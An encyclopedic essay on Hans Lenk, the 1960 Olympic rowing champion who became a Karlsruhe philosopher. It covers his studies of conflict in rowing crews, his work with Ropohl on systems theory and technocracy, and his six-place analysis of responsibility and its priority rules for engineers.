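# Hans Lenk: Olympic rower and philosopher of technology

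## Olympic rowing, studies and the road to a professorship, 1935–1969

Hans Lenk (Berlin, 23 March 1935 – Karlsruhe, 30 July 2024) was a German philosopher and rower who won an Olympic gold medal in 1960 and held a chair of philosophy at Karlsruhe from 1969 to 2003. Philosophers and engineers remember him mainly for his work on the ethics of technology and on what it means to hold someone responsible. In *On the death of Hans Lenk*, Armin Grunwald (2024) called him a pioneer of technology ethics in Germany and noted that he first became famous as a rower.

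Lenk began studying mathematics, philosophy and sport science in Freiburg in 1955. In 1957 he moved to Kiel, where he added sociology and psychology and stayed until 1961. As a student he joined the rowing club at Ratzeburg, a lakeside town in the same state as Kiel.

### Karl Adam and the Ratzeburg crew

The club's coach, Karl Adam (1912–1976), taught mathematics, physics and sport at the local grammar school. He had been student world champion in heavyweight boxing in 1937 but had never rowed. He learned about the sport by reading and watching others, as Buckhorn (2026) recounts in *Adam's Eight Coming to the Big Screen*, an announcement of *Adams Acht*, a feature film about the crew. Adam took charge of the school's rowing after he arrived in 1948 and helped to found the Ratzeburg club in 1953. In 1956 he coached the German scullers (rowers who pull two oars each) at the Melbourne Olympics.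 The German team did badly, and he came home determined to change how it trained.

His main idea was fitness. Rowing News' *The 365 Day Pursuit* gives his motto as "Technique brings seconds; physiology, minutes!" He borrowed interval training (hard bursts alternating with short recoveries) and fartlek (a continuous run at varying pace) from athletics, added heavy weights, and had his rowers train all year round.

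Adam still had views on technique. According to Peter Mallory in *The Sport of Rowing*, Adam thought it hopeless to match the power of the American crews and looked for a more economical stroke that kept the hull's speed as constant as possible. Water resistance rises roughly with the square of a boat's speed, and the power needed to overcome it with the cube, so a boat whose speed varies takes more energy to row than one that holds the same average speed evenly. Adam's rowers therefore put their blades in quickly but without a violent first heave, built up their effort through the pull, and rowed at a high stroke rate.

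He also pressed European boatbuilders for longer oars with shovel-shaped blades, longer slides for the seats, shorter hulls and adjustable riggers, the metal frames that hold the oars outside the boat. *Time* magazine reported in July 1965 that he had used his knowledge of physics to design a tulip-shaped oar with a better grip on the water. He had also placed the fourth and fifth oars on the same side to stop the boat from veering. Mallory, however, finds a precedent for every part of the Ratzeburg technique. Soviet crews had already rowed with the same quick recovery and high stroke rate, and the physiologist Archibald Maclaren had recommended a uniform hull speed in 1866. When the Ratzeburg crew toured the United States in 1963, it borrowed an American boat, and one of the oarsmen said they preferred it to every other except perhaps their own. Adam's originality probably lay in how he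 combined these elements and how much his crews trained.

### The 1960 final

Lenk raced in Rome in the eight, a boat with eight rowers, each pulling one oar, and a coxswain who steers. Five of the rowers and the coxswain came from Ratzeburg, and the other three rowers came from Ditmarsia Kiel, a student club. According to Olympedia, an online database of Olympic results, the United States had won every Olympic final it had rowed in this event since 1900; Britain won in 1908 and 1912, when the Americans sent no crew. In the heats on 31 August, Canada beat the Americans by nearly five seconds, and the Germans won their heat in 6:03.34.

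The 2,000-metre final took place on Lake Albano, outside Rome, on 3 September. Germany won in 5:57.18. Canada came second, Czechoslovakia third in 6:04.84, France fourth, and the United States fifth, almost 11 seconds behind the winners.

| Distance | Germany | Canada | German lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 1:26.00 | 1:26.75 | 0.75 s |
| 1,000 m | 2:55.88 | 2:57.23 | 1.35 s |
| 1,500 m | 4:27.48 | 4:30.20 | 2.72 s |
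| 2,000 m | 5:57.18 | 6:01.52 | 4.34 s |

Accounts of the last quarter differ. Allison Danzig of *The New York Times*, whose report Mallory reprints, wrote that Canada took the lead 300 metres or less from the finish, before the Germans raised their rate from 41 to 45 strokes a minute and rowed past. The crew, in the same history, say they led from the start. The split times support the crew. At 1,500 metres the Germans led by about 15 metres, a little less than the length of the boat. For Danzig to be right, Canada would have had to make that up within two or three hundred metres and then lose more than four seconds over the remaining distance. Lenk, in *Sporting Enthusiasm and Authentic Achievement*, remembered a lead of three quarters of a length with 500 metres to go and a full length soon afterwards, which fits the times well. He rowed in the bow seat, according to the publisher's note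 to his *Rowing home to Old Olympia*.

He had already won two European titles, in 1958 at Poznań in the coxless four (four rowers with one oar each and no coxswain) and in 1959 at Mâcon in the eight. The same crew that later won in Rome took the 1959 title by some 50 metres, according to *Walter Schröder*, the Olympics website's biography of Lenk's crewmate. The website's biography of Lenk, *Hans Lenk*, says he won a major international title every year from 1958 to 1961, but it names none for 1961, and there was very probably none. The same sentence appears in the biography of the coxswain, *Willi Padge*, which also credits him with a 1958 victory in the coxless four, a boat with no coxswain, so someone evidently copied the text from one crew member's biography to another's. Olympedia's *Jürgen Oelke* records that a different German eight, with a coxswain from a Berlin club, took silver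 at the 1961 European championships, and Lenk's own list of his crews includes nothing for that year. His next world-class results came as an amateur coach, with a European silver medal for a coxed four in 1965 and the world title for an eight in 1966.

### A dissertation on the Olympics

Kiel awarded Lenk his doctorate in 1961, a year after the gold medal, for a study of the modern Olympic Games. He published it in 1964 as *Werte – Ziele – Wirklichkeit der modernen Olympischen Spiele* ("Values, aims, reality of the modern Olympic Games"). Lenk identified the values the Olympic movement professes, such as fair competition and friendship between nations, and the aims that follow from them, then compared these with the Games as they really took place. The dissertation was partly philosophy and partly sociology, because analysing ideals cannot show whether athletes and officials live up to them.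 Lenk regarded it as the first book of its kind on the subject.

In the early 1960s he taught at the Olympic summer academy in Olympia. Decades later he still thought the Olympic values worth defending, as the title of his *S.O.S. – Save Olympic Spirit* (2012) shows. Some sixty years after his first visit, he returned to Olympia to open a philosophy contest for school students, which he described in *Rowing home to Old Olympia*.

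### Conflict inside winning crews

Lenk next studied rowing crews. Social psychologists at the time commonly held that a team needs internal harmony to perform at its best. Lenk didn't believe this because he had seen so much quarrelling in fast crews, and he had unusual access to the evidence. He published his first results in 1964, in a long article on conflict and achievement in rowing eights, and collected the work for English readers in *Team Dynamics* (1977).

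Lenk drew on his own crews and their successors: the four of 1958, the eights of 1959 and 1960, the eight that won the world title in 1962, and the two boats he coached in 1965 and 1966. His main instrument was the sociometric questionnaire, in which each member of a group names the others he would choose or refuse for some purpose, such as being his roommate or his neighbour in the boat. The researcher tabulates the answers and draws a diagram with an arrow for every choice. Cliques show up as clusters of people who choose one another and leave out the rest, and leaders as people on whom many arrows converge. Lenk also observed how the rowers behaved in the training camp.

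The 1962 eight counts against the harmony view, because it grew stronger over the season and became world champion despite its divisions. As Lenk describes it, a clique of the four supposedly strongest rowers dominated the boat, and the crew split emotionally into two factions, each with its own leader.

Lenk's explanation starts with the substitutes, who were almost as strong as the men in the boat, so nobody's seat was safe. Everyone had to prove himself in races between single sculls and other small boats. Adam's selection tests worked this way. Dietrich Rose, who rowed for him, told Mallory that the coach sat at the end of the dock while the rowers raced towards him over 560 metres. The results gave the crew a ranking they all accepted, which made quarrels over seats much less heated. Nobody could gain by slowing the boat, since a rower in an eight wins only if the other seven do, so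 the rowers directed their rivalry into training. Lenk concluded that cliques and leadership struggles are normal in top teams and can even raise performance, provided they don't tear the team apart.

Lenk concluded from this that coaches can use questionnaires to spot a coming conflict and open discussion to contain it. He also thought that a crew that helps decide its training and races identifies more closely with the plan and could find reserves of motivation that an authoritarian coach never reaches. The River & Rowing Museum describes Adam's rowers as "rebels but winners", a reputation that fits Lenk's theory.

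Among the half a dozen crews Lenk studied, a world champion eight with two hostile factions is enough to refute the claim that only harmonious teams reach the top. The evidence is thin for his stronger claim, that teams full of conflict are often more determined and more inventive than others. All his crews were successful, so he could not tell how many quarrelsome crews had failed. They also shared a coach or a coaching tradition. Adam's training might have made the 1962 crew faster whatever its members thought of one another, and the crew might have been faster still with less ill feeling. Lenk had rowed in or coached most of the boats, which gave him knowledge no outsider could have had but also a personal interest in the findings.

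Rowing may be a special case too. Few occupations have a test as clear as a single sculls race, and without an agreed ranking the same rivalries could fester. Finding out whether harmony and performance generally go together requires studies of many teams, including weak ones, on the scale of *Kohäsion und Effektivität leistungsorientierter Sportspielmannschaften*, a study presented in 1986 that followed 64 basketball teams over time. Lenk's practical advice has nevertheless held up well. Cambridge Judge Business School (2014) similarly warned managers against suppressing tension for the sake of harmony, though this agreement is not an independent test of his advice.

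### Logic and sociology in Berlin

While coaching, Lenk was also qualifying to become a professor at the Technical University of Berlin. German universities traditionally require professors to complete a habilitation, a second major qualification after the doctorate. Lenk completed his first, in philosophy, in 1966, the year the eight he coached won the world title. He published the thesis in 1968 as *Kritik der logischen Konstanten* ("Critique of the logical constants").

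Logical constants are words such as "and", "or", "not", "if" and "all", whose meaning stays fixed while the subject matter changes. The argument "If the lake is frozen, nobody rows; the lake is frozen; so nobody rows" remains valid when any other two statements replace the ones about ice and rowing, because its validity depends on "if" alone. Lenk asked what justifies these forms. Kant had drawn up a table of twelve forms of judgement and believed it complete, and philosophers after him tried to show why thought must take exactly such forms. Lenk examined such attempts from German idealism to his own day. "Critique" here has its Kantian sense of an inquiry into grounds and limits.

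Any such justification is circular, because an argument for the rules of "if" and "not" must itself use "if" and "not". Yet the rules are disputed. In classical logic, every statement of the form "p or not p" is true. Intuitionist mathematicians, whose school L. E. J. Brouwer founded, accept an "or" statement only when they can prove one of its two sides, so they don't accept "p or not p" when p is an unsolved problem. Both systems are workable, and a philosopher who calls one of them correct must give a reason that does more than restate its rules.

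Lenk completed a second habilitation in Berlin in 1969, this time in sociology. The same year he accepted the chair of philosophy at Karlsruhe.

### Achievement and the athlete's freedom

Sport now had severe critics among West German intellectuals, and Lenk, who knew both sport and academic life, answered them. An older theory held that sport compensates people for industrial work by giving them the movement, excitement and personal recognition that their jobs lack. The philosopher Theodor W. Adorno was more critical, arguing that sport trains the body to resemble a machine and so prepares people to serve machines. Around 1970, New Left writers added that sport diverts frustrations that might otherwise turn into political protest.

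Lenk examined these theories one at a time in *Sport – Gesellschaft – Philosophie*, a paper for a 1971 symposium in Canada. Against the theory that sport compensates for anonymous work, he cited a survey by the sociologist Hans Linde. If the theory were right, workers with the most anonymous jobs should have played the most, but Linde found them only about half as active as managers. The data were limited, and Lenk allowed that a narrower version of the theory might hold for ambitious people who suffer from being anonymous. But he objected that the critics had dismissed the survey for its small base without offering better evidence.

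Lenk objected on logical grounds to the claim that elite sport copies the patterns of industrial work. The sociologist Bero Rigauer had defined work so broadly, as purposeful activity aimed at satisfying needs, that the claim was true by definition and therefore uninformative about sport. Lenk found a similar looseness in Herbert Marcuse's attack on the "achievement principle". Marcuse used the phrase for the distribution of status by economic success, for forced and alienated labour, and for the way people form a personality through what they do. An athlete who trains because he longs to is a very good example of the third sense but hardly of forced labour.

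Lenk thought that achievement can be liberating when a person has chosen it, and he later called this *Eigenleistung*, "one's own achievement". As he put it, a person can be ordered to enter a marathon but not to set a world record. He also thought that a society that judged everyone by performance would be inhuman. The weakness in his view is that it can be unclear how far an athlete has chosen to compete. Lenk himself noted that a sports federation may threaten to withdraw an athlete's funding if he misses a training course, and the more an athlete depends on such money, the less he resembles a student who rowed at Ratzeburg because he wanted to.

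By the late 1970s Lenk was calling for the *mündiger Athlet*, an athlete who thinks and decides for himself (*mündig* is German for "of age"). Adam had extended self-determination to doping, writing in 1975 that a properly informed rower should make up his own mind about anabolic steroids. Lenk was among the first sports officials to demand unannounced drug tests during training, according to the Olympics website's *Hans Lenk*. In 1980, as a member of the West German Olympic committee, he opposed the boycott of the Moscow Olympics, but the committee voted to join it.

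## Karlsruhe, Günter Ropohl and the philosophy of technology, 1969–1980

Karlsruhe is the oldest technical university in Germany, and its founders modelled it on the École Polytechnique in Paris. Philosophers there met mostly engineers and scientists, and Lenk's colleagues were already used to talking to them. Lenk (1999) recalled in *Conclusion*, an essay on the humanities at his university, that the philosopher Simon Moser had run seminars with colleagues from other faculties after the Second World War. The Karlsruhe sociologist Hans Linde, whose survey of workers and managers Lenk used against the critics of sport, argued that technical objects shape and even dominate social life, a subject that other sociologists ignored.

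Engineers had their own reasons to listen. From the late 1960s the public increasingly blamed technology for pollution, and in 1972 *The Limits to Growth* warned that industry could exhaust the earth's raw materials. Engineers learned how to make a plant work, but their training hardly prepared them for people who asked whether it should be built.

Lenk also wrote for practising engineers. The bibliography in the yearbook *Wissenschaftsverantwortung* (Mieg, Lenk and Parthey 2020) lists a two-part article of 1971 in the newspaper of the Association of German Engineers (VDI), a newspaper piece of 1975 entitled "How powerful is an engineer?" and a 1978 article for consulting engineers, "One-dimensional specialists not wanted". He also wrote the foreword to a dissertation on the best way to fly a glider across country. For more than thirty years he and his Karlsruhe colleagues belonged to a VDI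 group on the engineer's place in society. Grunwald gives him part of the credit for the VDI's early interest in ethical questions.

Commentators abroad came to call Moser, Ernst Oldemeyer, Günter Ropohl and Lenk the "Karlsruhe school" of philosophy of technology. Lenk denied that the school existed as an institution. In the mid-1950s, the university had considered a centre for studying the conditions and effects of technology, but the centre never opened.

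### Günter Ropohl

Ropohl was an engineer who became a philosopher. He took his doctorate in engineering, worked on manufacturing technology and in 1971 published work on flexible production systems, which can switch from one product to another. At Karlsruhe he helped Moser run the *studium generale*, a programme of general education outside the specialist courses. In February 1978 the faculty of humanities and social sciences accepted his habilitation thesis, which he published in 1979 as *Eine Systemtheorie der Technik* ("A systems theory of technology").

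In the book's original preface, reprinted in *Allgemeine Technologie* (Ropohl, 2009), Ropohl thanked Lenk for encouragement and criticism, and for saving him from academic homelessness, both intellectual and practical. An engineer writing philosophy had no obvious department. Ropohl was later a professor in Frankfurt, where he taught until 2004. He changed the book's title for its second edition because the sociologist Niklas Luhmann had since made "systems theory" the name of a quite different theory, one about society.

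Lenk and Ropohl published their first joint article in 1974. Roughly speaking, Ropohl contributed the knowledge of machines and worked out the systems model in detail, while Lenk contributed the philosophy of science and the theory of action. Their first book together, *Technische Intelligenz im systemtechnologischen Zeitalter* (1976, second edition 1977), opens with a long essay by Lenk on engineers and interdisciplinary work.

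### What a systems description adds

*Technische Intelligenz* in the book's title means the technical intelligentsia, that is, engineers and other technical experts as a social group, not intelligent machines. Lenk used "systems-technological age" for a period in which firms and administrations link machines with one another, with information processing and with methods of management, instead of using them singly. Lenk (1998), in *Advances in the Philosophy of Technology*, dated his first attempts to describe this change to 1970. He noted, for example, that laboratories now search systematically through everything a technique could do and may find a use, or create a need, only afterwards. When so much is connected, a specialist in one part can't foresee what a change will do elsewhere. Engineers therefore need to understand society, and philosophers and sociologists need to understand technology.

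Systems theory was to give them a common language. Lenk and Ropohl made the case in *Systemtheorie als Wissenschaftsprogramm* ("Systems theory as a research programme", 1978), a collection they edited and to which Lenk contributed ten theses on the systems approach. Ropohl (1999), in *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems*, defined a system by four sets:

*S* = {*A*, *F*, *K*, *P*}

*A* contains the system's attributes, such as its inputs, outputs and states. *F* contains the functions that connect these attributes, *K* the parts, and *P* the relations between the parts. *A* and *F* describe the system from outside, while *K* and *P* describe it from inside. Each part may itself be a system, and the whole may be part of a larger one.

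A washing machine can be described on its own, as a device that turns dirty laundry, water, detergent and electricity into clean wet laundry, waste water and heat. Its parts include a drum, a motor, a pump and a heater, and a control unit switches each on at the right time. This description is enough to build or repair the machine.

Ropohl's systems theory of technology describes technical devices together with the people and organisations that make and use them, so the system that does the washing includes a person as well as a machine. Any system that acts has to perform physical work, process information and set goals. The machine now scrubs the clothes and times the rinses, while the person still sorts them, loads the drum, hangs up the washing and decides what counts as clean. Work can pass from person to machine because different structures can perform the same function, a principle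 Ropohl called equifunctionality. He left only the setting of goals to people. The next level up includes the household, the waterworks, the power station, the detergent manufacturer and the river that receives the waste water.

The wider description raises questions that the narrower one leaves out. An engineer who looks only at the machine will conclude that it saves labour, because washing a load takes far less effort than washing it by hand. But whether it saves a household time depends on how often people wash, and they can start washing more often once it is easy. In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek reported that American housewives were spending more time on laundry than in the 1920s, because families owned more clothes and washed them more often.

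Vanek, however, found this by comparing surveys of how people spent their time, without using systems theory. Critics complained that the theory merely restates in general terms what each discipline already knows. Ropohl answered that a shared vocabulary would be worth having even if the theory offered nothing else, and in his book he described the model mainly as a scheme for finding hypotheses, which is a fair account of its value. Engineers can use a systems description as a very good checklist for asking about habits and rivers, but somebody still has to measure them.

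In 1979 Lenk and Ropohl presented the programme to English-speaking readers in a 38-page essay, "Toward an Interdisciplinary and Pragmatic Philosophy of Technology". They wanted the field to be interdisciplinary because technical objects have physical, economic, political and environmental sides, and no single discipline covers them all. They also wanted it to be pragmatic, with philosophers starting from actual developments and practical problems and no longer looking for a single essence of technology.

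### Technocracy and the critics of technology

The word "technocracy" can mean rule by technical experts or rule by technical necessity. The sociologist Helmut Schelsky put forward the second idea in 1961, and it is harder to answer because it doesn't require any expert to want power. Suppose a country depends on an electricity grid, which fails unless supply matches demand from moment to moment. Engineers can calculate what keeps the grid running, and a minister from any party who overrules them will cause a blackout. As more of life comes to depend on such systems, elections can make a difference to fewer questions. The experts don't really rule either, since they only carry out what the equipment requires.

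Lenk began to argue against this view in 1971, and in 1973 he edited the collection *Technokratie als Ideologie* ("Technocracy as ideology"). He described "technocracy" as a cliché of social criticism in the title of its opening essay. In a 1984 passage reprinted in *HOLRIS 3*, he wrote that the social problems of technology are "at bottom, problems of social and political values". An engineer can calculate how to keep the grid stable, but not how much electricity a country should use or whether its people should accept the risks of nuclear power to get it. Ropohl's principle of equifunctionality also counts against Schelsky, because different kinds of power station can supply the same current and someone has to choose between them. Ropohl thought that people who treat technology as an independent power have failed to understand how it comes about through human decisions.

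In the early 1970s Lenk nevertheless warned of "systems-technocratic" tendencies, by which he meant that administrations would increasingly treat political and human problems as tasks for systems engineering. Unlike Schelsky, who saw this as a necessity, Lenk thought people could resist it. He sounded less confident in 1998, when he wrote that technology seems to take on the character of a fate and that large areas of its development seem to escape responsible decision-making.

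Lenk was right that Schelsky's thesis fails as a general law, since technical knowledge doesn't settle what people should aim at and there is usually more than one way to achieve an aim. But Schelsky described well what happens after a society has made its choice. A country that has built its suburbs around the car can't abandon it after one election. The freedom that Lenk defended is greatest before a technology is built, which is a strong reason to study its likely effects early.

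Another group of critics objected to modern technology as a whole. Martin Heidegger held that human beings cannot master the essence of technology by themselves. He saw the trouble in a way of looking at the world that treats forests, rivers and finally people as stock to be used. In his view, better engineering can't cure this, because the engineers who repair the damage see the world in the same way as those who caused it. Ivan Illich, a priest turned social critic, argued more concretely that beyond a certain point a technology defeats its own purpose. In 1974 he calculated that the typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car, parking it and earning the money to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles, which is less than five miles an hour and not much faster than walking.

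Lenk published a short article on the problems of "anti-technical cultural criticism" in 1978. He believed that technology has no single essence, and later criticised theories that reduce it to one trait, such as the domination of nature, as far too sweeping. A dialysis machine, a dam and a missile have too little in common for a single judgement to apply to all of them. Ropohl added that people who call for a return to nature forget the hardship technology has freed them from.

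This is a good answer to Heidegger if his "essence" has to be a trait that all devices share. Heidegger denied that it was anything technical, so his followers would say that Lenk had missed the point. The answer is much weaker against Illich, who judged the car by its results, including the hours at work and the layout of cities that a description of the vehicle alone leaves out. His argument is close to a systems analysis in Ropohl's sense, and refuting it means checking his figures and counting the benefits he ignored.

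### Actions as interpretation constructs

In 1978 Lenk argued that a human action can be described in different ways depending on who is describing it and why, much as a washing machine can count as a household appliance, a user of electricity or a source of waste water. His 72-page essay "Handlung als Interpretationskonstrukt" ("Action as an interpretation construct") appeared in *Handlungstheorien interdisziplinär*, a series of volumes on theories of action that he edited between 1977 and 1980. An interpretation construct is a concept, such as "action" or "motive", that people use to describe and order what happens, rather than something they observe directly.

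Suppose that a coxswain raises an arm on the start line of a regatta. A film would show the arm going up. An observer has to know a convention of the sport to say that the coxswain is signalling that the crew isn't ready. The observer has to consider the consequences to say that he is delaying the race, and attribute a motive to say that he is unsettling the crew in the next lane. All three descriptions may be wrong if he is only stretching a stiff shoulder, even though his muscles move in the same way in every case.

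The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had shown in 1957 that one movement can fall under many descriptions. In her example, a man moves his arm, works a pump, fills a water tank and poisons a household, all at once. Lenk went further and held that behaviour counts as an action only under an interpretation that relates it to a situation, goals and rules and ascribes it to someone. He treated motives the same way in a second paper of 1978. If he was right, a social scientist who counts "aggressive acts" has already interpreted what he saw and should be able to say which rules he used. Lenk later took a similar view of responsibility.

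*Interpretationskonstrukte* (1993) extended the idea from action to all knowledge. Lenk distinguished six levels of interpretation. At the lowest, the senses involuntarily sort edges, colours and movements. The second level consists of habitual patterns, by which we recognise an arm as an arm, and the third of concepts learned from other people, such as "signal". The fourth is deliberate classification, as when an umpire decides which rule applies, and the fifth is explanation and justification. At the sixth, philosophers interpret interpretation itself. People can change how they interpret more freely at the higher levels.

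In *Schemaspiele* ("Schema games", 1995), Lenk asked what underlies these interpretations. Ludwig Wittgenstein had used "language game" for the use of words within a shared activity, and Lenk was already writing about the idea in 1967, according to the bibliography by Mieg and colleagues. Lenk extended it to schemas, patterns that a person repeatedly activates in perceiving, thinking and acting, and connected them with findings about the brain. Many schemas need no words, such as an oarsman's feel for when to put the blade in the water.

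The main objection to this view is that it makes reality depend on description. If even the lowest level of perception is interpretation, nobody ever compares an interpretation with the uninterpreted world, and it is hard to see what could make one interpretation better than another. Two people with different schemas would seem to live in different worlds, and neither could be mistaken.

Lenk replied that he was a realist. He argued that interpretation shapes how people grasp the world but doesn't create it. A boat with a hole in it sinks whatever the crew calls it. He admitted that "a world independent of us" is itself a concept and therefore an interpretation construct, so nobody can prove from outside all interpretation that such a world exists. He defended the assumption that it does on practical grounds, because people can't act, fail and correct themselves without it. Ropohl held the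 same view of systems. He compared them to maps, which people draw for a purpose and which leave most things out but represent a real landscape.

This reply is convincing for boats and washing machines. It separates how we describe a thing from whether the thing exists, and it explains how a description can fail. It is less helpful with actions, because the physical movement is the only part that doesn't depend on our descriptions. If a coxswain raises his arm and says he was signalling, but the umpire says he was stretching, more film won't necessarily settle the matter. They need evidence about what he intended and agreement on what counts as a signal under the rules, and Lenk's theory implies that both require further interpretation.

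## Responsibility in technology and science, 1981–2020

In the early 1980s Lenk turned from describing technology to asking who is responsible for it. His essay "Verantwortung und technische Macht" ("Responsibility and technical power") appeared in 1981 in a collection that Ropohl edited. A longer paper from the same year, addressed to lawyers, discussed how technological power challenges ethics. Lenk recalled in the yearbook by Mieg and colleagues that his 1982 book *Zur Sozialphilosophie der Technik* ("On the social philosophy of technology") probably contained the first of the diagrams he used for the rest of his career to classify kinds of responsibility.

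The philosopher Hans Jonas had made responsibility a public theme in 1979 with *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* ("The imperative of responsibility"). Jonas held that the powerful must care for whatever depends on them, as parents care for a child, and he wanted this duty to replace the older idea of answering for what one has done. Lenk had written in the same year that people's responsibilities grow with what they are able to do. He accepted the duty of care but did not think it should replace the older idea. For example, a firm that poisons a river must look after the river in future and still answer for the poisoning. By Lenk's account, Jonas conceded the point when they discussed it.

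In 1984 Lenk argued in Karlsruhe's university magazine that no single person can really carry the responsibility for a very large technical project. He asked what use it would be for the head of a nuclear power station to resign after the worst accident its designers had planned for. A physicist from Jülich replied in a furious letter that engineers had to make sure a plant could withstand such an accident, and that the law held them to it. Two years later a reactor at Chernobyl exploded and the authorities removed the plant's head. Lenk likened the hunt for a scapegoat to a ritual of powerlessness. His example shows only that liability isn't enough. The physicist still had a point, because the threat of liability gives designers a reason to be careful beforehand.

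### The main books

*Technik und Ethik* ("Technology and ethics"), which Lenk and Ropohl edited in 1987, reached the widest audience. It appeared in Reclam's series of cheap pocket editions, and Grunwald credits it with giving countless readers concrete examples of how technology, ethics and responsibility are connected. A revised and enlarged edition followed in 1993.

By then Lenk's closest collaborator was Matthias Maring, a Karlsruhe philosopher who had written with him since 1984 and later published his own book on collective and corporate responsibility (2001). They edited *Technikverantwortung* ("Responsibility for technology", 1991), on codes of conduct, risk assessment and the weighing of goods, and *Wirtschaft und Ethik* ("Business and ethics", 1992). *Global TechnoScience and Responsibility* (2007) made Lenk's diagrams available in English. In 2017 he contributed two chapters to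 a German handbook on responsibility, one of them with Maring, according to the publication list *Hans Lenk* in *Phenomenological Reviews*.

### Responsibility as ascription

Lenk gave a late and full statement of his analysis in "Verantwortlichkeit in der Wissenschaft" ("Responsibility in science"), his essay of 2020 in the yearbook by Mieg and colleagues. He held that "responsible" is an incomplete word, like "taller". A sentence that calls someone responsible has six places to fill:

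1. **someone** (a person or a corporation) is responsible
2. **for** something, such as an action, its consequences, a state of affairs or a task
3. **towards** an addressee, to whom the person owes something
4. **before** an authority that judges or punishes
5. **by** a criterion, such as a law or a moral norm
6. **within** a domain of action.

The addressee and the authority can be different. A surgeon owes care to the patient but may have to justify herself before a court.

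In this view, people ascribe responsibility to someone under social, legal or moral norms rather than discovering it in that person. Lenk therefore counted it among his interpretation constructs, alongside actions and motives. It still has real effects, because many of the norms bind everyone and some carry penalties.

Lenk distinguished descriptive from normative ascriptions of responsibility, which people often make at the same time. "The inspector was responsible for the valve" may describe the inspector's job, but after an explosion it is usually a reproach. Lenk drew on the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie to keep the two uses apart. Whether someone acted intentionally is a question of fact, separate from the moral or legal question of whether others should hold him responsible. The answers usually agree, since people are generally held responsible for what they do on purpose. But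 the law can make the owner of a dangerous installation pay for damage that nobody intended, and a six-year-old who throws a stone on purpose isn't liable under the German civil code.

Lenk, along with the philosophers Roman Ingarden and Elisabeth Ströker, also noted that having a responsibility, accepting it and being called to account for it can each occur without the others. A manager may shirk a responsibility, for example, and a minister may accept responsibility for a blunder she knew nothing about.

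Lenk thought responsibility was only assigned, but that a society couldn't assign it to anyone it liked. In his view, the norms set conditions, such as intention or the ability to act otherwise, and evidence should show whether someone meets them. These conditions rule out holding the stars responsible, for example, but they don't explain why anyone must accept the moral norms. For that, Lenk fell back on Kant and the idea of human dignity. His analysis is therefore much better at showing what people disagree about when they argue over responsibility than at proving one side right.

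### Four kinds of responsibility

Filling the places differently yields different kinds of responsibility. To illustrate how they clash, Lenk described a case that he wrote had happened on the Rhine, in which a firm told one of its engineers to release waste into the river at night.

If the engineer opens the valve, he is causally responsible for what flows out. Lenk extended causal responsibility to omissions, such as leaving a leak unrepaired, and to failures of prevention, which matter especially for inspectors and safety engineers. The engineer's role responsibility consists of the duties of his job, including, on the face of it, the duty to follow instructions. Roles can also create informal duties, such as loyalty to a colleague.

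His moral responsibility is what he owes to anyone his action affects, whatever his job. Lenk called it "universal moral" responsibility because it applies equally to everyone in a comparable situation, unlike the strict morality that even the Mafia has for its own members. He thought it extends to distant effects, so that people in rich countries bear some indirect responsibility when coffee prices ruin farmers elsewhere. Legal responsibility depends on the statute, and in this case environmental law forbids the discharge. Lenk admitted that he had never found a really clear diagram for legal responsibility, because different branches of law use different concepts.

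Lenk believed that corporations can have moral as well as legal responsibilities, but he rejected the American philosopher Peter French's view that a corporation is a moral person.

### The napalm chemist

Lenk cited Louis Fieser, the Harvard chemist who led the development of napalm in 1942, as a scientist who refused any moral responsibility for his invention. American bombers dropped napalm on Japanese cities in 1945. Lenk didn't apply his six-place analysis of responsibility to the case, but doing so shows how Fieser and his critics could talk past each other.

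| Place | Role responsibility | Moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Fieser, as a government researcher | Fieser, alongside officers, officials and manufacturers |
| For what | Producing an incendiary that works | His contribution to the burning of people and homes |
| Towards whom | The government that commissioned it | The people under the bombs |
| Before whom | The officials in charge of the research | His conscience and other people's moral judgement |
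| By what criterion | The terms of the commission | The duty not to harm innocent people |
| In what domain | Wartime weapons research | Whatever he could foresee and influence |

Fieser met the requirements in the middle column, but "I only did my job" doesn't answer the charge in the right-hand column, which concerns other people and a different standard. Even by that standard, he isn't guilty of everything that followed, because he didn't choose the targets. Someone who believes that the war justified incendiary bombing will also reject the charge. The scheme can't settle that dispute, but it does show that the dispute is about the criterion.

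Lenk similarly held that Otto Hahn, who discovered nuclear fission, wasn't responsible for the atomic bomb, but that Edward Teller shared responsibility for the hydrogen bomb because he had worked to build it. Fieser knew that he was making a weapon, so his case is much closer to Teller's.

### The priority rules

To help people like the engineer on the Rhine, Lenk drew up rules for deciding which responsibility comes first. He took the first four largely from the American business ethicist Patricia Werhane and the eleventh from a German technical standard, DIN 31000. In shortened form, they run:

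1. Weigh the moral rights of each person affected before considering benefits.
2. If equally important basic rights conflict and nothing resolves the conflict, seek a compromise that considers everyone equally.
3. Only after weighing each party's rights, choose the solution that does the least harm to all.
4. Only then weigh benefits against harms.
5. If the parties still can't agree, seek a fair distribution of burdens and benefits.
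6. Put universal and direct moral responsibility before non-moral and limited obligations.
7. Put universal moral responsibility, as a rule, before role responsibility.
8. Put direct moral responsibility, in most cases, before indirect responsibility for distant effects, allowing for how grave and lasting those effects are.
9. Put universal and direct moral responsibility before the secondary responsibility of corporations.
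10. Put the public good before particular non-moral interests.
11. Put safety before economy.
12. Distinguish global, continental, regional and local effects on the environment, and give priority to those that decide whether a whole system survives.
13. Put ecological compatibility before economic use, except in emergencies such as famines and epidemics.
14. If human and social needs conflict with protecting nature in a particular case, put the human needs first, but usually try to meet both.
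15. Put concrete humanity before abstract demands and universal principles.
16. Put what is right for people before what is merely right technically.
17. Give very high priority to the survival and quality of life of future generations.
18. Plan so as to preserve as much freedom, flexibility and equality of opportunity as possible.
19. Keep many options open for people now and later, and so avoid exhausting resources or polluting on a large scale.
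20. Pass on today's freedoms to future generations where possible, with a fair share of what they need to live above bare subsistence.

It is clear from rules 6, 7 and 10 that the engineer should refuse. But the rules don't protect him from dismissal, and Lenk acknowledged that an employee who refused could suffer serious consequences. He therefore also called for the protection of whistleblowers.

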